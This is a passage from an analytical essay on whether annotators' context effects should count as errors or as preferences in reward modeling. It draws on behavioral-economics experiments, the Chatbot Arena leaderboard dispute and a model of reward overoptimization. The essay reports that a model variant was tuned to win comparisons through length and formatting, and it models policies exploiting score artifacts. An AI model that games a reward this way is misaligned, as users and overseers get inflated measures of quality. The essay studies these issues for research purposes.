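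Laboratory evidence at first looked even stronger. Economists often fit a curve to a person's choices between gambles to describe how much each additional dollar is worth to them, and treat the curve as a stable fact about that person. In *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015) changed the mix of amounts on offer, and the fitted curves changed shape as decision by sampling predicts. If that result held, how much a person seems to value extra money would depend on which gambles the experimenter chose.

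Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), a group that included Stewart and researchers from economics, re-examined the result in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*. They found the same change in the fitted curves in several new experiments, but also in versions of the experiment where decision by sampling predicts no change. When they compared choices directly, without fitting a curve, they found no sign of the effect. Their simulations showed that the change could arise from fitting an imperfect model of choice to different sets of gambles.

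Decision by sampling could still be right, but the re-examination removes much of the support that the 2015 experiments seemed to give it. The re-examination also matters for reward modeling, because the Bradley–Terry model is an imperfect model of choice too. If two teams fit it to different mixtures of responses and get different scores, their annotators may still have the same values, as in Xu and colleagues' pet example.

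A similar dispute concerns losses. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* replies to André and de Langhe (2020), who had criticized earlier evidence for decision by sampling. It maintains that people's acceptance of a gamble depends on the range of gains and losses they have seen in the experiment. It also reports that people's estimated loss aversion in one set of choices did not predict how they ranked against other participants in a second set. People may have no stable loss aversion to measure, or the usual method may measure it badly.

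Even if people judge by rank, it may still be possible to remove a context effect. Someone who has read thousands of answers may compare each new one with much the same mixture of remembered answers every day, so the rank she gives a particular answer would be nearly constant. A team could imitate this by scoring every response by its win rate against a fixed set of reference responses. This would give each response a single score with a clear meaning, but the score would still depend on the context the team chose as its reference set. In the bread example, a different set can put a different answer first.

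The lack of an internal scale doesn't rule out consistent preferences either. In *Learning What to Want*, Srivastava and Schrater infer preferences from past choices without calculating utilities, but still identify conditions under which an ordinary ranking describes those preferences well. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* claims only that people have no unique, instantly accessible scale of subjective value. Someone's impressions of how good an answer is might vary but have a stable average, which a team with enough labels could estimate. McKenzie and colleagues warn against treating constructed preferences as incoherent, because people might construct the same preference each time.

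### When a person's values leave the choice open

A person can also have clear values that don't rank every pair of options. She may be sure that accuracy and brevity both matter, and that response A is more accurate and response B is shorter, without thinking that either is better overall. If the two were tied, correcting a typo in A would make her prefer A. If she still can't rank them after the correction, her preferences are incomplete.

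*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* offers an explanation of why such gaps arise. Someone who chooses a car for its fuel economy and performance wants both to save money and to enjoy driving fast, and she may have no common scale for weighing these different values. People can trade off attributes that serve the same value, but otherwise they may resort to rules that avoid the tradeoff, such as choosing by a single attribute. A small change in context could then decide the choice by making one attribute more noticeable.

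The preference view has its strongest case against removing the effect of C when the annotator's values rank neither A nor B above the other. She chose A in the bare pair and B when C was present. In that case, neither choice was a mistake, and she has no underlying ranking of the two for a designer to restore. Both choices meet the standard of rationality in Sen's 1997 paper, which requires a person to choose an option that no available option beats, but doesn't require that option to be at least as good as every other.

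But it doesn't follow that the reward should include the effect. C only settled a choice that her values had left open, as a coin toss might have done. If she finds both A and B acceptable, a policy can write either without wronging her. She would have a complaint only if the policy wrote something she ranks below another available answer, such as C. The reward needs to preserve the rankings she does have, which are B above C and A without the typo above A with it.

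A single score can't represent A and B as unranked, so training would treat the choice that C happened to produce as evidence of a real difference. When a team pools the two contexts equally, A has a narrow lead. That lead could reflect an incomplete preference, a majority with a slight but definite taste for accuracy, or two groups with opposite tastes, and the score would be the same in each case.

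Sometimes the gap comes from the question. "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify a purpose, so the annotator has to weigh being well informed against saving time for a reader she knows nothing about. If the instructions say that the reader has an exam in five minutes, both attributes serve the same purpose and she may find the answers easy to rank. She might reverse the ranking for a reader who has a free evening and wants to learn to bake. Both rankings could belong in the reward, which would then have to depend on the reader's situation but still not on C.

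## Do users face the comparisons that annotators faced?

A user who saw C next to A and B might choose between A and B as the annotator did, and a reward that included C's effect would then predict her choice. People who treat context effects as preferences rely on such cases when they point out that users compare answers too. These cases support the preference view more strongly if users compare answers often and if their comparisons resemble those annotators make.

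### Where users compare answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer, with a note that their choice will help improve the product. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, describes one pair that differed only in the capitalization of the first letter, and other pairs in which both answers were wrong. Another post, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, objects that the side-by-side boxes are too cramped for complex answers.

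Users whom OpenAI asks to choose between responses are also working as annotators, because OpenAI asks in order to improve its models. They face these comparisons only because OpenAI asks for them, so it would be circular to keep a context effect in the reward just because it recurs there.

Some users also generate several answers so they can compare them. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a forum user, ZhurinovBeket, describes generating several versions of an answer and choosing among them. In *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber describes comparing attempts and merging their best parts. Both complained that the website no longer kept earlier attempts easy to access. A reply to ZhurinovBeket explains that "Try again" now replaces the previous answer, and suggests typing "regenerate" as a new message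 to keep both visible. A small change to the interface can therefore determine whether users see both answers as they compare them or have to remember one.

The subscriber who merges drafts also wants drafts that combine well. If the first has a good opening and a weak ending, the most useful second draft may be one with a good ending, even if it is worse overall. The second draft's value does depend on the first, but an annotator who picks the better of the two doesn't show how well they combine.

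Some products let users compare responses directly. Dartmouth's *How can I compare the results of two different models?* explains how users of the university's chat service can send one prompt to several models at once, or to several copies of the same model. Someone who pastes a question into two companies' assistants does the same by hand. ChatGPT users can also copy a conversation up to a chosen message and continue it in a new thread, as Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025) reports. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer service worker. These most resemble annotation with larger sets, because the worker picks one reply from a list.

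Users may more often compare an answer with ones they remember, although this is harder to observe. A regular user has some idea of how good an answer usually is, and she may notice when a new one is worse. This can happen even within one conversation, because ChatGPT can switch models from one message to the next, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Still, users very likely read a single answer in most cases, because comparing answers usually takes an extra step. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how often users ask for another attempt, and no comparable figure turned up for other assistants. The forum posts show only that some people compare answers, and people who complain about losing a comparison tool probably use it more than most.

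### What people can judge only side by side

Showing annotators one answer at a time would match how most users read, if most users see only one answer, but annotators would then miss whatever is hard to judge without a comparison. Hsee explains the reversal in salary offers with the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that such attributes carry little weight when people judge options separately and more when they see two together.

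*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a test in which 202 students said how much they would pay for CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, and half also learned the usual range of ratings on the market. The table gives the average prices.

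| What students knew about distortion | How they judged | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Side by side | \$228 | \$204 |
| Less is better | Separately | \$212 | \$256 |
| Also the range, 0.002% to 0.012% | Side by side | \$222 | \$186 |
| Also the range, 0.002% to 0.012% | Separately | \$222 | \$177 |

Students who saw only one machine and didn't know the range couldn't tell whether 0.01% was bad, so they paid more for the machine that held more discs. Students who knew the range ranked the machines the same way whether or not they could compare them. So in this experiment the side-by-side ranking was also the better-informed one, which fits Sher and McKenzie's explanation of such reversals.

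Factual accuracy and completeness often resemble the distortion rating. A reader who doesn't notice that an answer about bread skips a step would still care about the gap if she knew about it. An annotator who saw a fuller answer beside it can therefore better judge what the reader wants, even if she never compares two answers herself. Training on separate judgments could teach the policy that skipping steps doesn't lower its reward, because readers don't notice the missing steps.

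But comparison helps only where the answers differ. If both contain the same false claim, comparing them doesn't expose it. An annotator with the relevant facts in front of her could catch the error in either answer alone, much as the students who knew the range could judge either machine alone.

Users acquire some of this knowledge through experience. In another of Hsee and colleagues' studies, each student rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a single score from an unfamiliar test. When students knew nothing about the range of scores, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Someone who has read hundreds of answers from AI systems may likewise have a good sense of what counts as long or friendly, but she won't have learned which answers were accurate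 unless she checked them. A regular user's separate judgments may therefore come to resemble side-by-side ones much sooner for style than for accuracy.

### What side-by-side judgment exaggerates

Comparison can also draw attention to differences that matter little later. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine they were selling a book of their own poems. Some students saw four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others saw only one of the figures.

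| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, all four figures in view | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Happiness, one figure in view | 2.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Selling 240 copies instead of 80 added 5.2 points when students could compare the figures, but only 0.7 when they couldn't. Selling 80 copies instead of none made a large difference even to students who saw only one figure. Hsee and Zhang conclude that people who compare options tend to overestimate the effect of differences in degree, such as a bigger house, and are less likely to overestimate differences in kind, such as an interesting job instead of a tedious one.

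A later experiment in the same paper put people in almost the same position as an annotator. Students chose whether other students would write about a success in their lives while eating a 5-gram chocolate or about a failure while eating a 15-gram one. The choosers were told to make the recipients as happy as possible, and they knew that the recipients would never hear about the other option. Of the 55 choosers, 65% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. But among students who received just one of the two experiences, those who wrote about a failure rated the experience at −0.7 on a scale from −4 to 4, while those who wrote about a success rated it at 2.4. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

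An annotator also chooses between answers for a user who will probably see only one of them. She may prefer an answer with nine tips on kneading to one with five because she can see that nine is more, even though a reader given either answer alone would be equally satisfied. If the longer answer also buries the one instruction the reader needed, she has put a difference in degree (the number of tips) ahead of a difference in kind (whether the reader can find that instruction). Longer lists, extra headings and slightly warmer openings all seem likely to gain from this bias, and a reward model trained on side-by-side choices would learn to score them too highly.

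Two results limit this argument. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales figures with grades from a professor, the separate and side-by-side ratings were almost identical, because students already knew what each grade was worth. The bias should therefore be weaker for attributes that annotators and users know well. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The poem-book pattern appeared again, but people in that study only imagined their happiness, so the replication is weaker evidence about what people feel when they actually receive one option.

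The argument also assumes that a good answer is one the reader enjoys. That is reasonable for a birthday poem, but less so for a question about medicine. A reader may be no more satisfied with a list of nine drug interactions than with a list of eight, yet the ninth may keep her from taking two drugs that are unsafe together. A designer who discounted every difference users don't notice would discount some of the most important ones.

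### Why neither format is always better

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues from this kind of evidence that neither format is reliable in general. Joint evaluation offers more information, and sometimes it is clearly better. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about Sunstein's work, repeats an example in which people who see only one package of baseball cards tend to value ten good cards more than ten good cards plus three lesser ones. People who see both packages prefer the larger one, as they should, since the owner can throw the extra cards away.

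Sunstein objects that joint evaluation has faults too. People comparing two options can give too much weight to a characteristic that hardly affects their experience, and the contrast can distort how they see both options. He adds that people can be manipulated in either format, though for different reasons. A company could neglect whatever is hard to check if people read its answers one at a time, or add whatever is easy to notice if they compare its answers with a competitor's. The best format would be what he calls global evaluation, which considers far more than the two options present, but he says this is often not feasible. Telling the students the range of distortion ratings was a small step towards it.

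Sunstein therefore lets the choice of format depend on the goal, which in law might be to increase consumers' welfare, prevent discrimination or deter wrongdoing. In reward modeling, the goal can differ between attributes of the same answer. An annotator can best judge the accuracy of an answer about bread by comparing it with another answer or a list of facts. She might best judge whether its tone is pleasant without an alternative, because the reader will see the answer alone. A team would still have to think about each attribute separately, as the baseball cards show. Unlike weak cards added to a good set, three weak paragraphs added to ten good ones can make an answer worse, because a reader can't discard them without first reading them. The separate judgment could therefore be the more accurate one for length.

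### Which effects carry over to use

Suppose a team decides that a response is worth whatever users would judge it to be worth in the situations where they meet it. Its value is then an average over those situations:

$$V_{\text{use}}(y) = \sum_S q(S)\,J(y,S)$$

As before, *J*(*y*, *S*) is the judgment of response *y* when the comparison set is *S*. The new term, *q*(*S*), is how often users face *S*, and for most users *S* would contain only *y*. Pooled labels weight the same judgments roughly by *p*(*S*), how often annotators faced *S*. Even if users and annotators reacted identically, the labels would match *V* only if *p* and *q* were similar or the set made no difference to the judgments.

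In the bread example, half of the labels came from sets with C, and A's pooled share was 51%. If only 2% of the users who choose between A and B also see C, A's share among all these users is about 59.6%, almost the same as in the bare pair. So a team has very little reason to let decoys influence half of its labels just because some users see them.

Users and annotators also get their sets of responses in different ways. A team samples the responses an annotator sees from one or more models without regard to what she thinks of them, whereas a user often asks for another attempt because the first one disappointed her. The ChatGPT Pro subscriber, for example, describes retrying when an answer is useful but incomplete. The second answer then follows a poor one, which could make it look better than it would to an annotator who read two randomly drawn answers.

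| Situation of use | Where the alternatives come from | Effects that could recur |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, new user | No other AI answers | Those of separate evaluation |
| One answer, regular user | Earlier answers she remembers | Contrast |
| Second attempt | An answer that disappointed her | Contrast; extra value for a draft that adds something |
| Several models on one screen | Models she selected | Those of joint evaluation; decoy effects with three or more |
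| List of suggested replies | The product's own selection | Attraction, compromise, similarity |

Attraction and compromise effects have much chance of recurring only in the situations in the last two rows, and a designer could most plausibly argue for keeping them there. But suppose a slightly worse copy of one suggested reply leads a customer service worker to pick that reply over a better one. The effect helps to predict her choice, yet the customer still gets a worse answer. To keep the effect in a reward, a designer would also need a reason to think the worker wants the choice it produces, such as something she learned from the copy or her dislike of picking the most flattering option.

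### Do models that win comparisons serve users better?

A 2025 dispute partly tests whether success in side-by-side comparisons predicts how useful a model is in practice. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. When Meta announced the launch of Llama 4 Maverick that April, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison).

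The experimental version differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement that Willison also reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its responses in these were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version had ranked second, but the standard version ranked 32nd when the operators added it.

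The gap suggests that customization can greatly improve a model's results in comparisons. It doesn't establish that the experimental version was less useful than its rank implied, since both ranks come from votes on pairs. The site's style control setting, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. Either its content was better too, or voters liked aspects of its style that the adjustment missed. There is also reason for caution about the rankings themselves, because The Decoder reports that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, although the differences in score were often marginal.

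Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the problem went beyond one model. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4, and they argue that a company can gain by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several tends to overstate the model's strength. When they submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

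Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals of those two scores overlap. It also disputed the size of the advantage from private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

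When a company picks the best of 27 variants, part of the winner's lead is luck, which fades as new votes come in. The company also selects for whatever makes voters choose one response over another. That advantage matters more for the question of comparisons, and new votes won't remove it. A variant that wins because of its emoticons, for example, would keep winning with new voters. Arena says that any substantial gain has to come from real improvements, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This assumes that the model people choose side by side is the best one to use.

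Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when a company trains on data from the leaderboard. They trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena comparisons. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
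|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. Arena objects that a language model, GPT-4o, judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have responded the same way.

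Even with human judges, the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of comparison. The training data came from the same population of users as the test prompts, and those users have unusual interests. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A model could improve by learning what these people ask about, which would help them even if they saw only one answer at a time. MMLU doesn't measure that improvement, so a flat MMLU score doesn't rule out a real gain for Arena's users.

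Bansal and colleagues' smaller experiment addresses the question more directly because it changed only how people judged the answers. The policy selected with side-by-side choices lost its lead when people scored answers one at a time. This is a reason to doubt that winning comparisons predicts an answer's value to someone who reads only that answer. But the crowdworkers hadn't written the instructions and didn't need to act on the answers. A user who follows an answer about baking bread finds out later whether the loaf rises, and neither way of collecting judgments records that.

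## Can data show whether an effect is error or preference?

A team that knew every choice an annotator would make from every possible set of responses could predict exactly when adding C would move her from A to B, but it couldn't tell from those choices alone whether C had misled her or helped her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behavior can settle this kind of question without a further assumption.

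### Different wants, the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is how much she values each thing she could do, and the planner is whatever turns those values into choices, including all her biases. They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behavior anyway.

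That planner is absurd, but more plausible planners cause the same problem. Each row of the table gives a possible account of the annotator in the bread example.

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | From A and B | From A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by C | A most | Picks the best answer, unless a decoy draws her to the one it resembles | A | B |
| Helped by C | B most | Overlooks brevity until C makes her notice it | A | B |
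| Changing taste | A without C, B with C | Always picks what she wants | A | B |
| Contrary | B without C, anything but B with C | Always picks what she wants least | A | B |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | Follows a habit unrelated to what she wants | A | B |

If C misled her, her mistake was choosing B, and if C helped her, it was choosing A. If her taste changed, she made no mistake. More choices wouldn't show which account is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever she chooses next. A good statistical fit wouldn't show it either, because different accounts can fit equally well. Shubatt and Yang's model of attraction effects assumes that each option has a fixed value, but someone could write a model with changing values that predicts the same choices.

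The result matters for an assistant that acts on what it infers. As long as every reward remains possible, any behavior the assistant chooses will, under at least one reward, fall short of the best behavior by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't eliminate even the contrary one. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that contains both her reward and her planner can also generate her choices, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the choices alone. The absurd accounts come very close to that minimum. One such account is the shortest program for her choices plus a line stating that she wants whatever the program picks. If a rule about decoys shortens the description of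 her choices, this account can use the same rule. The contrary account puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, which reverses what she wants but leaves her choices the same and barely lengthens the program.

The proof assumes that the programming language can express steps like these briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to specify how large the mistake was in each case. The argument doesn't need the conjecture, though, because we can't use simplicity to pick the right account even if the accounts are equally complex.

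Choosing an account therefore requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. People rely on such beliefs whenever they recognize each other's mistakes. For the attraction effect, a designer might assume that an answer's value can't depend on a rejected answer. That assumption rules out a change in the annotator's taste, but doesn't show whether C misled or helped her. To decide that, the designer needs another assumption, such as Bernheim and Rangel's rule that a choice doesn't count if the person misunderstood the options. A team can then use data to check whether the annotator misunderstood them.

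### Testing whether judgments are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a genuine preference stays the same when an annotator is asked the same question again. In the current version of their paper, titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, they use this assumption to sort annotators' responses into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Sign | Suggested treatment |
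|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | The answer changes when the same item comes up again | Drop it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | The rating makes no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
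| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes | The answer passes the tests | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated responses to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 19.91%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. But the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and a person who gives different scores to different responses isn't being inconsistent.

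An appendix to the same paper gives a rate of 54.9% for a pool of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity standard. People rarely type the same prompt twice, so a pool this large probably includes many different responses to a single prompt. This makes the 54.9% a poor measure of instability.

Ghafouri and colleagues then read the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that was still forming. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

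The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four kinds by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that sort of content. The repetition test couldn't have sorted them, because all 44 had failed it. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

PRISM's design also allows for a context effect. People saw up to four responses from different models at the start of a conversation, and two from a single model after each later message. The reply to "Hello" might have scored 10 beside a warmer greeting and 100 beside a broken one. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the response and the model, but they don't report matching the other responses on the screen. Some of what they call non-attitudes could therefore be contrast effects. Since PRISM records the scores of all the responses, researchers could check whether scores for the same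 response change with the alternatives shown beside it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated direct comparisons instead of scores. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs in which someone had called one response much better. This gives cleaner labels but discards the close pairs, where a context effect is most likely to change the winner.

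### How many harm labels change?

The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated requests to an AI system, not its responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in the dataset. In 240 of 673 cases (35.66%), a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points.

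However, only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 cases people rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The overall figure therefore counts many correct distinctions as inconsistencies.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other request in the pair. But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts were about 15 points apart, so many people may have noticed a difference in meaning.

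Ghafouri and colleagues also checked how many prompts switched between harmful and harmless by majority judgment when they removed inconsistent raters. Their main text gives 18.6% of prompts, but an appendix gives 17 of 150 (11.3%). Removing consistent raters instead switched 11 prompts (7.3%). The two counts add up to 28, or about 18.7% of the prompts, which may be the source of the 18.6% figure.

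The 7.3% is a useful comparison because it shows that many labels change whichever raters the team removes. Removing inconsistent raters changed only six more labels than removing consistent ones. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, whose labels can change with small shifts in the average.

This analysis also measures inconsistency differently, by how widely a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues built the prompts to range from harmless to very harmful, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them will look inconsistent, while someone who gives almost everything a 90 will look consistent. This could partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign that inconsistency biases judgments towards leniency. They leave open whether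 filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

### Why an unstable judgment can be valid

In simplified notation, the consistency test expects that someone with a genuine preference about item *x* will satisfy

$$P\big(r(x,c_1)=r(x,c_2)\big)\approx 1$$

where *r* is her response, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are two situations that pose the same question. For a context effect, the dispute is precisely about whether they do. Sen's guest, who leaves the last apple but would take one of two, would fail the test, although she has good reasons for both choices. A team has to decide which situations are equivalent before it can run the test, so the result can't show whether that decision was right.

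Whether the bread annotator passes depends on how the team repeats the question. Suppose she always picks A when offered only A and B, and always picks B when C is also offered. If the team repeats each set unchanged, her choices stay the same and both judgments count as genuine, although they conflict. If the team adds or removes C the second time, her choice changes and both judgments fail.

Combining the two designs would at least measure the effect. Suppose annotators reverse their judgments in 32% of repeats when nothing changes, and in 40% when the team swaps the third response. The swap then adds about 8 percentage points to the ordinary rate of reversal. The team would know how much the third response matters, but not which judgment to keep.

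Ghafouri and colleagues count constructed preferences as a weak signal. They distinguish responses that contain no information from ones that are informative as long as the framing stays fixed. That distinction is a reason not to filter out every judgment that changes with context. Even if an annotator's choice is informative given the options she saw, the team still has to find out what it is evidence of.

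### Four further tests

A team could show the annotator both of her judgments, with and without C, and ask which one she stands by. This assumes that people recognize their own mistakes on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt this, citing a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. Looking back at both judgments is also a context, and the annotator can still see C. The team could vary the order in which it shows the two judgments, give arguments for each, and count only verdicts that stay the same.

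Another test replaces the comparison set with the information it contained. Sher and McKenzie did something like this when they passed one group's estimates of programming experience to another group. If people who see only A and B switch to B after reading a fact they could have learned from C, that fact is enough to produce the effect. The team must assume that it has identified the right fact and that the fact is true. If the effect doesn't reappear, the team may have missed the relevant information, or the annotator may have had a reason unrelated to information, as Sen's guest did.

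The team could also give each person one of the answers at random and find out later how well it served them. Nobody has to compare answers, but the test assumes that the measure captures what people wanted. People who rate their satisfaction just after reading may not notice what an answer left out. The test also needs many users when the answers are close in quality. Distinguishing a satisfaction rate of 60% from one of 55% would take about 1,500 users per answer, at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power.

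Finally, the team could check whether the effect recurs when users choose between answers for their own purposes. If it does, the effect isn't limited to the annotation task. But treating the recurrence as evidence of a preference assumes that users choose well, unlike the customer service worker whom a decoy misled.

### One case through all the tests

Suppose someone asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive while she is away for two weeks. One answer tells her to feed it and put it in the fridge. A second answer gives the same advice but is 200 words longer. Of 100 annotators who see both, 65 prefer the longer answer. But when separate groups see one answer each, the shorter one scores higher, with an average of 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.8.

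These judgments could be the same whether the extra 200 words explain how to revive the starter after the trip or merely repeat the advice. The table uses invented results to show how the tests might turn out in each case.

| Test | Extra text explains how to revive the starter | Extra text is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Do judgments stay the same when the format stays the same? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they stay the same when the format changes? | No | No |
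| Do annotators stand by the long answer after seeing both results? | Yes | Yes, because it seems thorough |
| Does the long answer score higher alone once people know what a full answer should cover? | Yes | No |
| Are its readers more satisfied right away? | No | No |
| Do more of its readers have a healthy starter a week after the trip? | Yes | No |
| Do users who see both answers choose the long one? | Yes | Yes |

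Stability, endorsement and recurrence give the same results in both cases, so a team can't use them to tell useful text from padding. A team that relied on endorsement and recurrence would reward the padding. One that relied on immediate satisfaction would penalize the instructions on how to revive the starter, because readers don't yet know they will need them.

Supplying the missing information separates error from preference if the team does it fairly. If the team copied its list of points from the long answer, people would mark the short one down for any difference, even an unimportant one. Someone who knows about sourdough should therefore write the list without seeing either answer. The condition of the starter after the trip also separates error from preference, and it deserves the most weight here because the person asked in order to keep the starter alive. A birthday poem has no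 comparable outcome, so a team would have to rely more on what the reader says about it.

If the extra text is useful, the long answer should get a higher reward, and that reward shouldn't depend on the short answer. The instructions for reviving the starter are just as useful to someone who never sees a shorter version.

The result would be different if the user wanted both answers, the short one to tape to the fridge as a reminder and the long one to save for her return. The long answer might be worth having only alongside the short one, since it would be too slow to consult on its own. Telling people what a full answer should cover wouldn't reproduce this preference, and readers who received only the long answer wouldn't be more satisfied. A team could easily conclude from those two results that the preference was an error. To find out that it wasn't, the team would have to give some users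 both answers or ask them why they wanted the long one.

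## What happens to context effects when a policy is optimized hard?

A context effect that shifts only a few judgments may still matter. Even if it adds little to the score of an average response, it may add much more to the scores of the highest-scoring responses. Overoptimization means training a policy so hard against the learned score that true quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising.

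To see when this happens, write the learned score of a response *y* as

$$r(y) = u(y) + c(y)$$

where *u* is the response's value to the user and *c* is an artifact, meaning everything else in the score. The artifact includes whatever the comparison sets behind the labels added to the fitted scores. If the preference view is right about a particular effect, that effect belongs in *u* instead.

A context effect stays in *c* only if the reward model can predict it from the prompt and the response. For example, the model could predict the effect if annotators consistently overrated long lists when judging responses side by side.

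### When optimization still helps

Suppose *u* and *c* are independent and normally distributed across a policy's responses, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 for *u* and 0.5 for *c*. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118.

Best-of-16 draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.766 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning score averages 1.118 × 1.766, or 1.97. For independent normal variables, a high score divides between its two parts in proportion to their variances:

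$$E[u \mid r=s] = \frac{1}{1+0.25}\,s = 0.8\,s, \qquad E[c \mid r=s] = 0.2\,s$$

The winner therefore has an average value of 1.58 and an average artifact of 0.39. For best-of-1000, the multiplier is 3.241 instead of 1.766.

| Responses drawn | Winning score | Value *u* | Artifact *c* | Value if the score had no artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
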